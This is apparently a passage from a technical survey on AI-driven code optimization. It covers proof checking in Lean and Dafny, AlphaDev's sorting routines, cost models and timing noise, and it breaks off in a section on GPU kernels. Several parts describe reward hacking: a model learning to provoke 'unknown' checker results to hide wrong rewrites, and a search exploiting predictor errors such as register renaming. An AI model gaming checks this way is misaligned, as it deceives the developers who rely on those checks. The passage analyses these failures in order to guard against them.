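Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, had an AI agent write a faster version of a Lean function and a proof that it always gives the same result as the original. The agent succeeded on 156 of 189 functions. The median speedup over all 189 was only 1.117×, but the three largest, up to 128,292×, came from replacing summing loops with formulas. Lean's ordinary integers have no size limit, so the overflow in the 32-bit example can't occur there.

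The setup also blocks some ways of cheating. Lean checks each proof in a fresh copy of the code, so the agent can't change the original function, add false axioms or substitute different compiled code. The agent never sees the inputs used for timing.

For complete applications, Ye and colleagues first had agents translate existing C, C++, Go and Rust programs into Lean. Proved rewrites in 17 of these translations made 47 of 51 tested uses faster, with an average speedup of 1.12 times, but the optimized Lean programs still ran at only about 15% of the original programs' speed on average. The proofs compare only the Lean program before and after optimization, so a proved rewrite can preserve a translation error. In a larger set of 40 translated programs, the translations passed about 88% of the tests that the originals passed.

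Other results suggest that models can write substantial proofs but still need an independent checker. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) reports machine-checked proofs for more than thirty algorithms in Dafny, another verification language. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) asked five models to prove 200 pairs of small programs equivalent. The checker accepted 56.4% of first attempts and about 80% of final proofs after feedback.

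Some of those accepted proofs relied mostly on a solver. In the first attempts by two of the models, steps that the model had assumed without proof covered about 94% of the program statements in accepted proofs. The solver checked these assumptions by unrolling loops to a fixed limit, so an accepted proof might still miss an error like the one at n = 65,536. The models were also unreliable at judging claims, accepting 27 of 411 claims that the solver had refuted.

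### When the checker returns "unknown"

An unknown result is little evidence for or against a rewrite's correctness. The pair that timed out in the 2019 experiment came from a standard compiler and was probably equivalent, but the one rewrite that Trivet left unresolved was wrong. The original code adds x to zero n times, and the rewrite returns x × n. If n is zero and x is LLVM's poison value, the original never uses x and returns 0, but the rewrite returns poison.

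If a program has to be correct, developers should therefore keep the original code when the checker can't decide. They can first try other solvers or other ways of writing the formula. Churchill and colleagues ran two solvers with two descriptions of memory, gave each combination 30 minutes per proof step, and used whichever finished first. Waiting longer often helps less. According to Liao and colleagues, raising the time limit of Alive2, the LLVM checker, from one minute to five gave less than 5% more results.

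Breaking the proof into smaller steps can work better. Alive2 could not prove within two hours that (x / y) × y ≤ x for 32-bit unsigned numbers. Trivet proved it in under six minutes, because the model could reason about the algebra instead of individual bits. But *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* reports that a complete program can fail to verify even when each part verifies on its own.

Training with a speed reward adds a further problem, because the model can learn to cause unknown results. If an unknown result receives the full reward for speed, the model can hide an error behind arithmetic that is too hard for the solver. A smaller reward can also encourage this. For example, if unchanged code and unknown results both receive 1 and code found to be wrong receives 0, a wrong rewrite receives more when the checker times out than when it finds the error.

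Giving no reward for unknown results removes that incentive, but it also discourages correct rewrites with loops or multiplications, which may offer the largest gains. Developers can reduce this effect by letting the model submit its own proof. Another language model's verdict is a poor substitute for a proof. Ye and colleagues cite a system that combined bounded checking with a language-model judge and had a false-acceptance rate of 33.8%.

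Developers should also record unknown results separately from refuted rewrites and examine a sample of the unknown results. A rising share of unknowns during training may mean the model is attempting harder optimizations or has learned to write code the checker can't analyze.

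## AlphaDev: sorting routines found with a latency reward

A finite set of tests can show whether a program that sorts a handful of numbers is correct, so a checker for this task never has to return "unknown". *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system that learned to write short sorting routines in x86 assembly. Its training reward depended on both correctness and speed, much like the rewards developers now use for language models.

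Library sorting functions split a long array into smaller and smaller pieces and pass the smallest ones to a special routine. They call this routine so often that even a small speedup can matter.

### Writing code as a game

Mankowitz and colleagues treat writing a program as a single-player game. AlphaDev starts with an empty program and appends one instruction per move. The state of the game is the program so far, plus the contents of the registers and memory after running it on a set of test inputs. Each move earns a reward based on how well the outputs match the expected ones and how fast the program is. To win, AlphaDev must produce a program that is both correct and fast.

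The method extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for playing chess and Go. A neural network estimates which instructions are promising and how much reward the rest of the game will bring. A tree search uses these estimates to look several moves ahead before choosing an instruction. The network then trains on the games played to predict the search's choices, so the next search starts from better estimates. STOKE, by contrast, makes random edits to a whole program.

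The developers also ruled out some moves by hand. For example, AlphaDev cannot use a register that has no value yet or make two comparisons in a row.

For programs without jumps, the speed reward is a penalty on length, because shorter programs of this kind usually run faster. For programs with jumps, AlphaDev uses measured latency. For each measurement, the system runs the program on 10,000 random inputs and reads a cycle counter in the processor. During training, it collects 1,000 measurements across ten machines and takes the fifth percentile. Mankowitz and colleagues chose a low percentile because most disturbances, such as cache misses, can only make a program slower. They used 100 machines for the final comparisons.

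Measuring the latency of every candidate would take too long, so the network has a second output that predicts latency, and the search relies on these predictions. AlphaDev measured fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated, which would be fewer than 240 in the largest reported search, of 12 million programs. A bad prediction can lead the search toward slow code, but it can't make an incorrect program pass the correctness tests.

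### One copy fewer

The human benchmark for sorting a fixed number of elements is a sorting network, a fixed series of steps that each put two values in order. On x86, a step usually takes four instructions: a copy, a comparison and two conditional moves, which copy a value only if the comparison had a certain result. Sorting three elements takes three steps, so with three instructions to load the values and three to store them, the whole routine takes 18 instructions.

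Mankowitz and colleagues list a 17-instruction version that AlphaDev found. Here a, b and c are the three values, and p is the address of the first:

```
mov    r8d, [p+4]    ; r8d = b
mov    edx, [p+8]    ; edx = c
mov    ecx, [p+8]    ; ecx = c
cmp    ecx, r8d
cmovge edx, r8d      ; edx = smaller of b and c
cmovl  ecx, r8d      ; ecx = larger of b and c
mov    r8d, ecx
mov    eax, [p]      ; eax = a
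cmp    r8d, eax
cmovge r8d, eax      ; r8d = smaller of a and ecx
cmovl  ecx, eax      ; ecx = largest of all three
mov    [p+8], ecx
cmp    eax, edx      ; compare a with the smaller of b and c
cmovle r8d, edx      ; r8d = middle value
cmovg  eax, edx      ; eax = smallest value
mov    [p+4], r8d
mov    [p], eax
```

The saving is in the last step, which puts r8d and edx in order. The standard code first copies r8d because the step may overwrite it. AlphaDev's program instead uses a, which is still in eax. If a is no larger than edx, r8d also equals a, so a copy would hold the same number. If a is larger, the program overwrites eax anyway. Mankowitz and colleagues call this the AlphaDev swap move.

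The paper's swap move takes three values, A, B and C, and returns min(A, B), max(min(A, C), B) and max(A, C). It sorts them correctly only if an earlier step has already put B and C in order. Given 3, 2, 1, for example, it would return 2, 2, 3. In *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, Justine (2023) translated the published fragment into assembly, ran it on 3, 1, 2 and got 2, 1, 3. The missing earlier step, which Justine blamed, doesn't explain this result, because 1 and 2 are already in order and the paper's formulas give 1, 2, 3. The translation takes the smaller of A and C where the paper takes the larger.

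With length as the speed reward, AlphaDev matched or beat the human benchmark on every task:

| Routine | AlphaDev's instructions | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 elements | 17 | 18 |
| Sort 4 elements | 28 | 28 |
| Sort 5 elements | 42 | 46 |
| Sort up to 3 elements | 21 | 33 |
| Sort up to 4 elements | 37 | 66 |
| Sort up to 5 elements | 63 | 115 |
| Decode a VarInt (a compact integer format) | 27 | 31 |

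For arrays of varying length, the human benchmark has a separate network for each length. AlphaDev's routine for up to four elements instead uses the same code to sort the first three elements whenever there are more than two, then inserts the fourth in the right place if there is one. With measured latency as the reward, AlphaDev's routines for varying lengths took 4 to 6% less time than the human ones.

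In *Minimizing Sorting Networks at the Sub-Comparator Level*, Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp (2024) found one pattern behind all of AlphaDev's shorter sorting networks. A step can skip copying a value if a register from an earlier step already holds the right value whenever that value matters. They used a solver to look for copies that could be skipped this way in networks of up to 128 elements. For seven elements, this gave a program of 74 instructions, compared with AlphaDev's 76. For five, AlphaDev's program was still one instruction shorter, because it also reused a value loaded from memory.

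### Every ordering, including ties

AlphaDev's fixed-length sorting programs only compare and move the input values, using no constants or arithmetic, so their behavior depends only on how the inputs are ordered. A program that sorts 2, 3, 1 correctly must also sort 500, 7000, 10 correctly, because both lists have the same relative order.

Three values can come in 13 orderings: six in which all the values differ, six in which two are equal, and one in which all three are equal. Testing one example of each proves that a program works for all 2^96 possible inputs of three 32-bit numbers. Unlike most programs that language models write, AlphaDev's programs could distinguish the input numbers only by comparing them with each other, so they also couldn't cheat by recognizing the test inputs.

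The number of orderings grows from 75 for four elements to 541 for five and 4,683 for six. The tests for six elements slowed training considerably. Under the zero-one principle, a sorting network that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s also sorts every sequence of numbers, so a network for six elements would need only 64 tests.

But the zero-one principle applies only to programs built from whole compare-and-swap steps, and AlphaDev uses separate instructions for comparing and moving. Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 sequences of four 0s and 1s but turns 4, 3, 2, 1 into 2, 2, 3, 4.

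Replacing numbers with 0s and 1s can create ties that hide a bug. For example, replacing every number in 4, 3, 2, 1 that is at least 2 with 1, and the rest with 0, gives 1, 1, 1, 0. At one point the program compares the third number with the larger of the second and fourth, and moves the smallest number into place only if the third is greater or equal. With the original numbers it compares 2 with 3, so it doesn't move the smallest number, which is lost. With 0s and 1s it compares 1 with 1, so it makes the move and the output is correct.

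Mankowitz and colleagues proved that the zero-one principle still holds if every conditional move involves only values within the range of the two that the program last compared. They also derived a stricter condition that AlphaDev can check using only 0s and 1s. This condition requires that if the last two values compared were equal, the source and destination of the conditional move both hold that value. The 26-instruction program fails this check on 1, 1, 1, 0, because it compares two 1s and the move then copies a 0.

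AlphaDev could test six-element programs on 64 inputs instead of 4,683 by allowing only conditional moves that meet the condition. The restriction may exclude some correct programs, possibly including shorter ones. A version of AlphaDev that used the shortcut saved three instructions for six elements, two for seven and one for eight.

The conditions matter in practice. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp proved a similar zero-one result for the copies they removed, then tried a more general search where it no longer holds. In that search, a solver restricted to 0s and 1s often accepted further removals, but a solver for all integers rejected them all.

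### Permutations miss ties

Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, built a search for the same kind of sorting program. They note that the zero-one principle doesn't apply to separate compare and move instructions, so they test every permutation of the numbers from 1 to n. They write that a program that sorts them all is "correct for all inputs", since the order of equal elements doesn't matter.

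This isn't true for their instruction set, as a program for two elements shows. Here r1 and r2 hold the elements, and s is a spare register that starts at 0:

```
cmp   r1, r2
cmovl s, r1     ; if r1 < r2, s = r1
cmovg s, r2     ; if r1 > r2, s = r2
cmovg r2, r1    ; if r1 > r2, r2 = r1
mov   r1, s
```

| Input | s before the last instruction | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1, 2 |
| 2, 1 | 1 | 1, 2 |
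| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 1 |

The program sorts both permutations of 1 and 2. If the inputs are equal, neither move into s happens, so s still holds 0 and the program overwrites one of the inputs with it.

Four instructions are enough to sort two elements, so a search for the shortest program wouldn't return this one. But the same error can occur in a program of minimal length. Ullrich and Hack print an 11-instruction program for three elements that handles ties correctly and begins by copying the first element into the spare register. If it instead compared the first and third elements, then copied the first only if the third was greater, it would still have 11 instructions and sort all six permutations, but it would turn 5, 7, 5 into 0, 5, 7. Ullrich and Hack's search can't distinguish the two programs, because it treats programs as equivalent if they behave the same on every permutation.

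Adding ties to the tests would take little extra computation, since the number of test cases would rise from 6 to 13 for three elements and from 24 to 75 for four. Random 32-bit inputs wouldn't help because they almost never include equal values, as in Bansal and Aiken's tests.

### Eighty inputs and a hash function

The VarInt decoder got a much weaker check than the sorting routines. Google's Protocol Buffers format uses VarInts to store small integers in fewer bytes. Each byte holds seven bits of the number, and its top bit indicates whether another byte follows. The number 300 becomes the bytes 10101100 and 00000010. Without their top bits, these are 44 and 2, and 44 + 2 × 128 = 300.

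AlphaDev's decoder ran about three times as fast as the human benchmark. One of its tricks is to subtract 128 from the first byte, a single instruction that clears the top bit if it was set and records in a processor flag whether it was. Doing both usually takes two instructions.

A decoder's output depends on the exact input, so testing every ordering wouldn't help. Mankowitz and colleagues used 80 inputs that cover common uses of the format, but five bytes can encode any of the 4.3 billion 32-bit numbers, so these tests could catch errors but not prove the decoder correct. The decoder is short and has no branches, so an equivalence checker like Souper's could probably have covered every input.

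AlphaDev also produced a hash function, which turns data into a number that programs can use to look the data up quickly. *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) reports that the function was 30% faster for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes and that Google added it to its open-source Abseil library. A hash function has no single right answer, but a good one rarely gives different inputs the same number. An expert who reviewed the work said that the new function almost passed a standard test suite and worked well on real data, so the team tried it in production and never had to withdraw it. As with floating-point accuracy, a speed reward for such code needs a minimum quality that developers choose in advance.

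### Where the 70% came from

Mankowitz and Michi reported that the new routines made LLVM's C++ library, libc++, up to 70% faster at sorting short sequences and about 1.7% faster for more than 250,000 elements. The full results show the change in running time on three processors:

| Processor and data type | 5 elements | 262,144 elements |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Skylake, 32-bit integers | -70.9% | -1.0% |
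| Intel Skylake, 64-bit integers | -71.0% | -1.3% |
| Intel Skylake, floats | -71.1% | +1.2% |
| ARMv8, 32-bit integers | -61.0% | -1.7% |
| ARMv8, 64-bit integers | -59.1% | -0.5% |
| ARMv8, floats | -59.2% | -1.6% |
| AMD Zen 2, 32-bit integers | -69.7% | no clear change |
| AMD Zen 2, 64-bit integers | -73.7% | -2.8% |
| AMD Zen 2, floats | -78.6% | -0.8% |

On Skylake, sorting floats also became slightly slower at most other lengths from 16 elements up.

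The large gains for short arrays are relative to the old library code, which used conditional jumps. Processors predict which way a jump will go and lose time when the prediction is wrong, which happens often on random data. The new routines avoid these jumps, and Mankowitz and colleagues credit both this change and the swap move for the improvement.

The results for four elements suggest that most of the speedup came from removing the jumps. AlphaDev saved no instructions there, and Justine's translation of the new library code shows an ordinary sorting network of five steps, yet sorting four elements took 57 to 75% less time than before. A human-written sorting network could have provided that gain, so the 70% figure is a poor measure of what AlphaDev's search added. A speed reward should likewise use the best code already available as its baseline.

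Justine also tested the small routines inside a complete sorting function, which sorted 255 megabytes a second on an Intel Core i9. The function reached 275 megabytes a second when it used a simple insertion sort for short pieces instead.

Gamal Aly, Jensen and ElAarag (2025) reported larger gains in *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks*. AlphaDev's routines for six to eight elements made their merge sort 1.5 to 2 times as fast on random arrays. But the version they compared it with split arrays down to single elements, so any good routine for short pieces might have helped, and they didn't test a human-written one. The same routines barely changed the speed of quicksort on random arrays.

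### Shorter, faster and cheaper to find

Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that a brute-force search of about 10^32 programs had proved that no program shorter than 17 instructions could sort three elements. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presents two shorter programs that do. One has 14 instructions and uses a loop. The other has 15 instructions and no jumps, and it combines the results of three comparisons into one number, which it uses to look up in a table where each element belongs.

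Both programs use instructions that were probably outside the brute-force search. Ullrich and Hack confirmed the minimum for programs made only of moves, comparisons and conditional moves. Like Massalin's claims that a program was the shortest possible, their result holds only for a particular set of instructions.

Neri also wrote a straightforward C version that compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's. This version ran 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast as AlphaDev's program, depending on the compiler and processor. Neri's benchmark drew equally from all 13 orderings, so it included far more ties than random integers would.

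Ullrich and Hack challenged the amount of computing power that AlphaDev used. Their search runs each partial program on all permutations at once and counts how many different arrangements of the elements remain. A program that has reduced six arrangements to two is probably closer to sorting than one that still has five. The search drops programs that fall too far behind. It ran on a notebook computer, whereas AlphaDev trained on specialized AI chips, with up to 512 more processes playing the games. Ullrich and Hack compare the search times:

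| Elements | Ullrich and Hack | AlphaDev | AlphaDev's random search from a correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 seconds | 6 minutes | 0.4 seconds |
| 4 | 2.4 seconds | 30 minutes | 0.6 seconds |
| 5 | 11 minutes | about 1,050 minutes | about 345 minutes |

The search was about 100 times as fast as AlphaDev for five elements and more than 700 times as fast for three and four. At this setting, the search may miss the shortest program.

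For three elements, Ullrich and Hack listed all 5,602 shortest programs and timed each one. The fastest took 5.8 milliseconds on their benchmark, compared with 6.7 for AlphaDev's program and 10.9 for the slowest. Inside a quicksort, the best of these programs beat AlphaDev's by less than 4%. Ullrich and Hack got a larger gain by switching to instructions that directly return the smaller or larger of two numbers, which let them sort three elements in 4.6 milliseconds.

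For four elements, a two-week exhaustive search found no program of 19 instructions, which proves that 20 is the minimum. Adding four loads and four stores gives 28, the same length as AlphaDev's program. The result holds even though the tests left out inputs with ties, because any correct program must also sort the permutations that were tested. The proof covers only programs built from the four types of instruction used in the search, and the reported size of the search space corresponds to a single spare register.

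Another experiment shows the effect of leaving out tests. None of the general-purpose solvers in the experiment could find a program that sorted all 24 permutations of four elements. With only some of the permutations as tests, one solver returned a program in 23 minutes, but every program it found before the time limit was wrong.

Mankowitz and colleagues also compared AlphaDev with a version of STOKE adapted to sorting. STOKE failed to find the best programs when it started from nothing. When it started from a correct, nearly optimal program, it matched AlphaDev on three to five elements and needed less computation. For arrays of varying length, AlphaDev found faster programs even when STOKE started from such a program.

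The two searches in that last comparison had different goals, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the search method. Measuring latency after every random edit would have taken too long, so the random search minimized length and measured latency only at the end, for the correct programs. AlphaDev could aim for low latency throughout because its network predicted latency. That prediction may explain part of AlphaDev's advantage.

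DeepMind argues for AlphaDev by pointing to what it found without starting from an example. Mankowitz and Michi compare the swap move to "move 37", which DeepMind's AlphaGo played in a 2016 match and experts first took for a mistake. AlphaDev also worked on several kinds of task, while Ullrich and Hack's search depends on a measure of progress specific to sorting. The expert reviewer called the work a great incremental change but not a revolutionary one, and added that removing an instruction doesn't always make code faster, because a processor can run several at once.

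### The code in libc++

The patch *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (Klauser, 2022) added the sorting routines to libc++ on April 8, 2022, more than a year before the AlphaDev paper appeared. DeepMind's team had translated AlphaDev's assembly into C++, which each compiler turns into its own machine code. For five elements, they used a 43-instruction program instead of the shortest one because it led to more efficient C++.

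The translation sometimes lost the saved instruction. *Refactor `__cond_swap` and `__partially_sorted_swap`* (Ashouri, 2024) proposed a rewrite that would remove one copy instruction from the compiled three-element sort on x86-64. It also addressed unnecessary swaps of equal elements, which the existing code could make. These swaps are harmless for integers, since equal integers are interchangeable.

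Klauser closed the proposal in September 2024, and later versions of the library keep the original method. Klauser (2024) had reorganized the surrounding code that August in *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit*, and reapplied the change in October after it was reverted. LLVM's later source code still contains the jump-free routines, including the three-element step based on the swap move.

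AlphaDev's exhaustive tests covered the assembly programs, so they don't show that the C++ versions are correct on every compiler. Another sorting library, djbsort, comes with tools that check the compiled code itself. They unroll the code into a program without loops, convert that into a sequence of minimum and maximum operations, and verify that the sequence sorts every array of a given length.

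## Predicted speed versus measured speed

A search that tries millions of candidates can rarely time each one. AlphaDev timed only a tiny fraction of its programs, STOKE timed only its final candidates, and both relied on predicted speed for the rest. Predictions can be wrong about how the processor behaves, and measurements can also be misleading.

### Adding up latencies

STOKE estimates a program's running time by adding up the latency of each instruction, which is the number of cycles it takes to produce its result. Schkufza and colleagues chose this method because timing a candidate reliably means compiling it and running it many times, which would have slowed the search too much. On their benchmarks, the sum closely tracked real running times. The outliers were programs with unusually high or low instruction-level parallelism, the extent to which a processor can run a program's instructions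 at the same time.

If a processor can start four additions per cycle and each takes one cycle, four independent additions take about one cycle, but four that each need the previous result take four. The sum of the instruction latencies is 4 in both cases, so a search that minimizes this sum won't favor breaking up a chain of dependent additions. Adding eight numbers one after another takes seven cycles and adding them in pairs takes three, but both versions use seven additions and so have a latency sum of 7.

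The sum can also rank programs in the wrong order. Eight independent additions score 8 and take about two cycles, while a chain of five dependent additions scores 5 and takes five cycles. At the end, STOKE times the programs that score within 20% of the lowest, but this corrects only small errors. If the chain of five had the lowest score, STOKE would time only programs that score 6 or less, so it would never time the eight independent additions, which are faster.

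### When longer code is faster

AlphaDev's simplest speed measure was program length. To test it, Mankowitz and colleagues used a random search to generate correct sorting programs of various lengths, then timed them. They calculated the correlation between length and latency, which is 1 if latency rises in a straight line with length and 0 if there is no such trend:

| Routine | Correlation |
|---|---|
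| Sort 3 or 4 elements | 1.00 |
| Sort 5 elements | 0.98 |
| Sort 6 elements | 0.99 |
| Sort 7 elements | 0.98 |
| Sort up to 3 elements | 0.65 |
| Sort up to 4 elements | -0.02 |
| Sort up to 5 elements | -0.68 |

The fixed-length routines have no jumps, so the processor runs every instruction. The other routines use jumps to skip code that an input doesn't need, so their total length is a poor measure of how much work the processor does. For up to five elements, the longer programs tended to be faster, so a reward for short code could have favored slower programs.

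Even with a correlation near 1, length may not identify the fastest of several close competitors. The three-element programs that Ullrich and Hack timed were all the same length, but the fastest was nearly twice as fast as the slowest.

Length also doesn't account for some instructions taking longer to run than others. On a competitive-programming problem, AlphaDev found a 29-instruction program that was faster than a 13-instruction human solution because it replaced multiplications with additions and subtractions. Size was also a poor guide to speed for Souper's version of Clang, which was smaller but slower.

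### Models of the processor

Performance engineers use more detailed predictors, which estimate how many cycles a processor needs for a basic block, a sequence of instructions with no jumps into or out of the middle. The estimate is the average number of cycles per repetition when the processor runs the block repeatedly.

LLVM's predictor, llvm-mca, simulates the block using the compiler's descriptions of each processor, but it does not model the part of the processor that fetches and decodes instructions. Ithemal is a neural network trained on measured running times. *uiCA* (Abel and Reineke, 2021) is a more detailed simulator of Intel processors. Intel doesn't document many of the details the simulator needed, so Abel and Reineke worked them out by timing small test programs.

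Chen, Brahmakshatriya and colleagues (2020), in *BHive*, introduced a benchmark for testing such predictors. It contains more than 300,000 measured blocks, according to MIT News. Abel and Reineke removed unsuitable blocks, measured the rest more carefully and added a version in which each block runs in a loop. They also tested a very simple formula for Intel's Skylake processor:

cycles = max(instructions / 4, memory reads / 2, memory writes).

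Skylake can decode four instructions, read memory twice and write once per cycle, so a block can't run faster than this. The results for Skylake were:

| Predictor | Average error, copies in a row | Average error, in a loop | Pairs in the wrong order, in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| uiCA | 0.45% | 0.38% | 0.5% |
| Ithemal | 8.28% | 13.66% | 12% |
| llvm-mca | 15.61% | 12.01% | 10% |
| Simple formula (adjusted for loops) | 17.28% | 10.03% | 10% |

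(The last column converts the reported rank correlations into approximate shares of pairs, ignoring ties.)

On loops, the simple formula had a lower average error than Ithemal or llvm-mca. But it ignores chains of dependent instructions, so it predicts one cycle for four additions whether or not they depend on each other. STOKE's sum gives 4 in both cases, which is too high when the additions are independent.

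A block's measured speed also depends on how it is repeated. One two-instruction block takes 3.44 cycles per repetition when many copies follow each other in memory. In a loop it takes one cycle, even with an extra jump instruction, because the processor can reuse instructions it has already decoded. Ithemal was trained on measurements of consecutive copies, which helps explain its larger error on loops.

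BHive's original measurements also contained errors. Almost 20,000 measurements showed blocks running faster than is physically possible on Skylake, partly because the measuring tool repeated short blocks too few times. A predictor trained on such data can learn the errors.

### Why a search finds a model's errors

A predictor's average error describes typical code, but a search selects the code with the lowest predicted running time. Among equally fast candidates, it selects the one whose running time the predictor underestimates most, and trying more candidates tends to turn up larger underestimates. Running the predictor again doesn't help, because it makes the same error each time. As with solver errors, training a language model on the selected code can make these underestimates more common.

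Abel and Reineke list assumptions that such predictors commonly make. One is that the code comes from a compiler or a "reasonably competent, non-adversarial programmer", but a search for the best score may produce code that neither would write. Another is that every memory access finds its data in the processor's fast cache. Under that assumption, replacing a calculation with a lookup in a huge table seems fast, even if fetching the data from main memory takes hundreds of cycles.

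Ritter and Hack (2022) describe AnICA, a tool that looks for such weaknesses by comparing two predictors. It generates random blocks until the two predictions for a block differ by more than half their average. It then removes instructions from that block as long as the disagreement remains, and generalizes the result into a description of similar blocks.

Two versions of llvm-mca differed this much on 23% of 10,000 random four-instruction blocks. Ithemal's prediction for a single bit-rotation instruction changed depending on which register the instruction used, while the other tools predicted no difference. A search that relied on Ithemal could therefore improve its score just by renaming registers. Developers could use a tool like AnICA to test a cost model before training with it. Comparing two predictors would miss errors they share, but AnICA can also compare a predictor with real measurements.

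A model can also be accurate on average but poor at ranking. *On the Limits of Machine-Learned Ranking for Modern Microarchitectural Policies* (2026) shows this for policies that govern how a processor works. Suppose two programs take 100 and 102 cycles. A model that overestimates both by 20% still ranks them correctly, but one that overestimates the first by 2% and underestimates the second by 2% reverses their order, although its errors are a tenth as large.

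### The same program at different speeds

Timing real programs avoids these modeling errors but introduces noise. In *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (2023), Shypula, Madaan and colleagues timed 500 pairs of identical programs as if one were an optimized version of the other. The average "speedup" was 1.12 times, and among the top 5% of pairs it was 1.91 times. Averaging ratios adds to the effect, since one pair at 2 and another at 0.5 average 1.25 rather than 1.

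Shypula and colleagues switched to gem5, a processor simulator that reports the same running time for a deterministic program on every run. *ECO* (2025), which describes another system for optimizing code with language models, also uses gem5 and notes that the simulator takes more computation than ordinary timing.

A repeatable result can still be misleading. In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) measured how much faster programs ran with GCC's -O3 optimization setting than with -O2. They varied the total size of the environment variables (text settings the operating system passes to a program) and the order in which the linker joined the compiled files, neither of which should matter.

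The benchmark program lbm appeared anywhere from 12% slower to 9% faster with -O3, depending on the size of the environment variables. The operating system loads these variables into memory before the stack, so changing their size moves the program's local variables to different addresses, and the processor handles some addresses faster than others. Link order also changes the addresses of code and data. The jpegxl speedup in Popescu and Lopes's study had a similar cause.

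Repeating a run with the same memory layout doesn't remove this bias, and neither does using a simulator. On the m5 simulator, a predecessor of gem5, changing the link order made one program's apparent speedup vary between 0.8 and 1.1.

AlphaDev's library benchmarks may include a speed difference that the new code didn't cause. With a single element there is nothing to sort, so the old and new functions both return immediately. On an ARM processor, the new version still measured 4% slower for 32-bit integers, with a p-value that rounds to 0.000. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute this to noise because the running time is so short. But repeated measurements of each version varied by less than 1%, so a steady difference, such as in memory layout, seems more likely. A low p-value makes random variation an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the new code caused the difference.

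Mytkowicz and colleagues recommend measuring both versions under many randomly varied setups. For the program perlbench, they combined 22 link orders with 22 environment sizes. Across these 484 setups, -O3 made it 0.7% faster on average, plus or minus 0.3 percentage points. When only the link order varied, results had ranged from 8% slower to 10% faster. None of the 133 conference papers they surveyed adequately addressed this bias, and the median speedup in papers that reported one was only 10%.

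If a speed reward always uses the same setup, a model can earn it by adding or removing code that happens to move a busy loop to a better address. The gain may disappear when the code becomes part of a larger program.

### The luckiest of a thousand

Selecting the fastest measurement creates another bias, even if each measurement is right on average. Suppose a search times 1,000 equally fast programs once each, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 2%. The fastest measurement will typically be about 3.24 standard deviations below the true time, so the winner looks about 6.5% faster than it is. The expected exaggeration grows with the number of candidates:

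| Equally fast candidates | How much faster the winner looks |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1% |
| 100 | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 6.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 9.7% |

The remedy is to time the winning program again and discard the measurement used to select it. The new measurement has no selection bias because the search didn't use it to choose the program.

Measuring the chosen program again corrects its reported speed, but the search may still have chosen the wrong program. If one of the 1,000 programs is 3% faster than the rest, it has the best measured time in only about one search in 20. If the search keeps the best 100 programs for a second round, the faster program is among them about 59% of the time. Timing each of those programs 100 times reduces the noise to 0.2%, which is enough to identify the faster one if it is there. Because the second round also selects the program with the best measured time, the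 final speedup should come from a third measurement. The same applies to the final candidates that STOKE times.

*KernelFoundry* (Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues, 2026) describes an evolutionary search for GPU code that keeps the best program of each type until a better one replaces it. In any search like this, a program that happened to run unusually fast when it was timed can prevent faster programs from replacing it, unless the search times it again.

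KernelFoundry reduces noise by warming up the GPU for at least a second and then measuring for at least another second. Its speed score also stops rising once a program reaches a target, by default twice the baseline speed, so any further measured speedup doesn't raise the score, whether it comes from noise or a real improvement.

Averaging over many tasks also reduces random noise. On *SWE-fficiency* (2025), a benchmark in which language models speed up real software projects, the overall score varied by less than 0.5% across three runs. That stability helps when comparing models, but not when computing a reward for a single program.

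### Forecasts in newer searches

Timing has become a bottleneck as language models write candidate programs faster than GPUs can test them. Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *GPU Forecasters* that one search used 25,600 GPU evaluations to optimize a single piece of code. They had language models predict how much faster a candidate would run than a reference program. Each model gives a probability for each of eight ranges of speedup, so a search can accept confident predictions and time only the uncertain candidates on a GPU.

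In a test on 480 GPU programs, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B ranked candidates by predicted speed. Timing only its top 1% found a candidate within 30% of the best speedup, and timing the top half found one within 6%. Without further training, the model overestimated the speed of slow programs and underestimated the speed of those more than four times as fast as the reference, so a search that relied on its predictions could miss the best candidates.

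Gemini 3 Flash ranked programs better, but its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 62 percentage points, so a search could not safely use that confidence to decide which candidates to time. Reinforcement learning with a reward for accurate probabilities reduced the gap for GPT-OSS-20B from 44 to about 34 points and slightly improved its ranking, but the average error of its speedup predictions increased.

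With these predictions, the search could consider several times as many candidates using the same number of GPU measurements, and it found faster programs on most tasks. But Khan and colleagues trained the model only on programs that had run successfully, so its predictions apply only to working code. The search still has to check that a promising candidate gives the right answer.

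## GPU kernels and tensor programs

A graphics processor (GPU) runs thousands of threads, or separate sequences of instructions, at once. A GPU kernel is a function that all these threads execute, usually on different parts of the data. Training and running large neural networks takes so much GPU time that a faster kernel can save a lot of money. Developers increasingly have AI systems write kernels.

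A GPU groups threads into warps of 32 and blocks of up to about a thousand, and a kernel may launch thousands of blocks. Each thread has its own registers. The threads in a block also share a small, fast memory, and all blocks share a larger, slower device memory. Fast kernels keep data in shared memory where they can, so threads often read numbers that other threads wrote.

### A race that tests can miss

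Suppose threads 0 and 1 each store a number and then add up both numbers. Here t is the thread's own number, and buf is in shared memory:

```
buf[t] = x[t];             // store this thread's number
y[t] = buf[0] + buf[1];    // add both numbers
```

If x contains 3 and 4, both threads should get 7. But neither thread waits for the other to store its number. If buf starts out filled with zeros, the answers depend on the order of events:

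| Order | Thread 0 | Thread 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both threads store, then both add | 7 | 7 |
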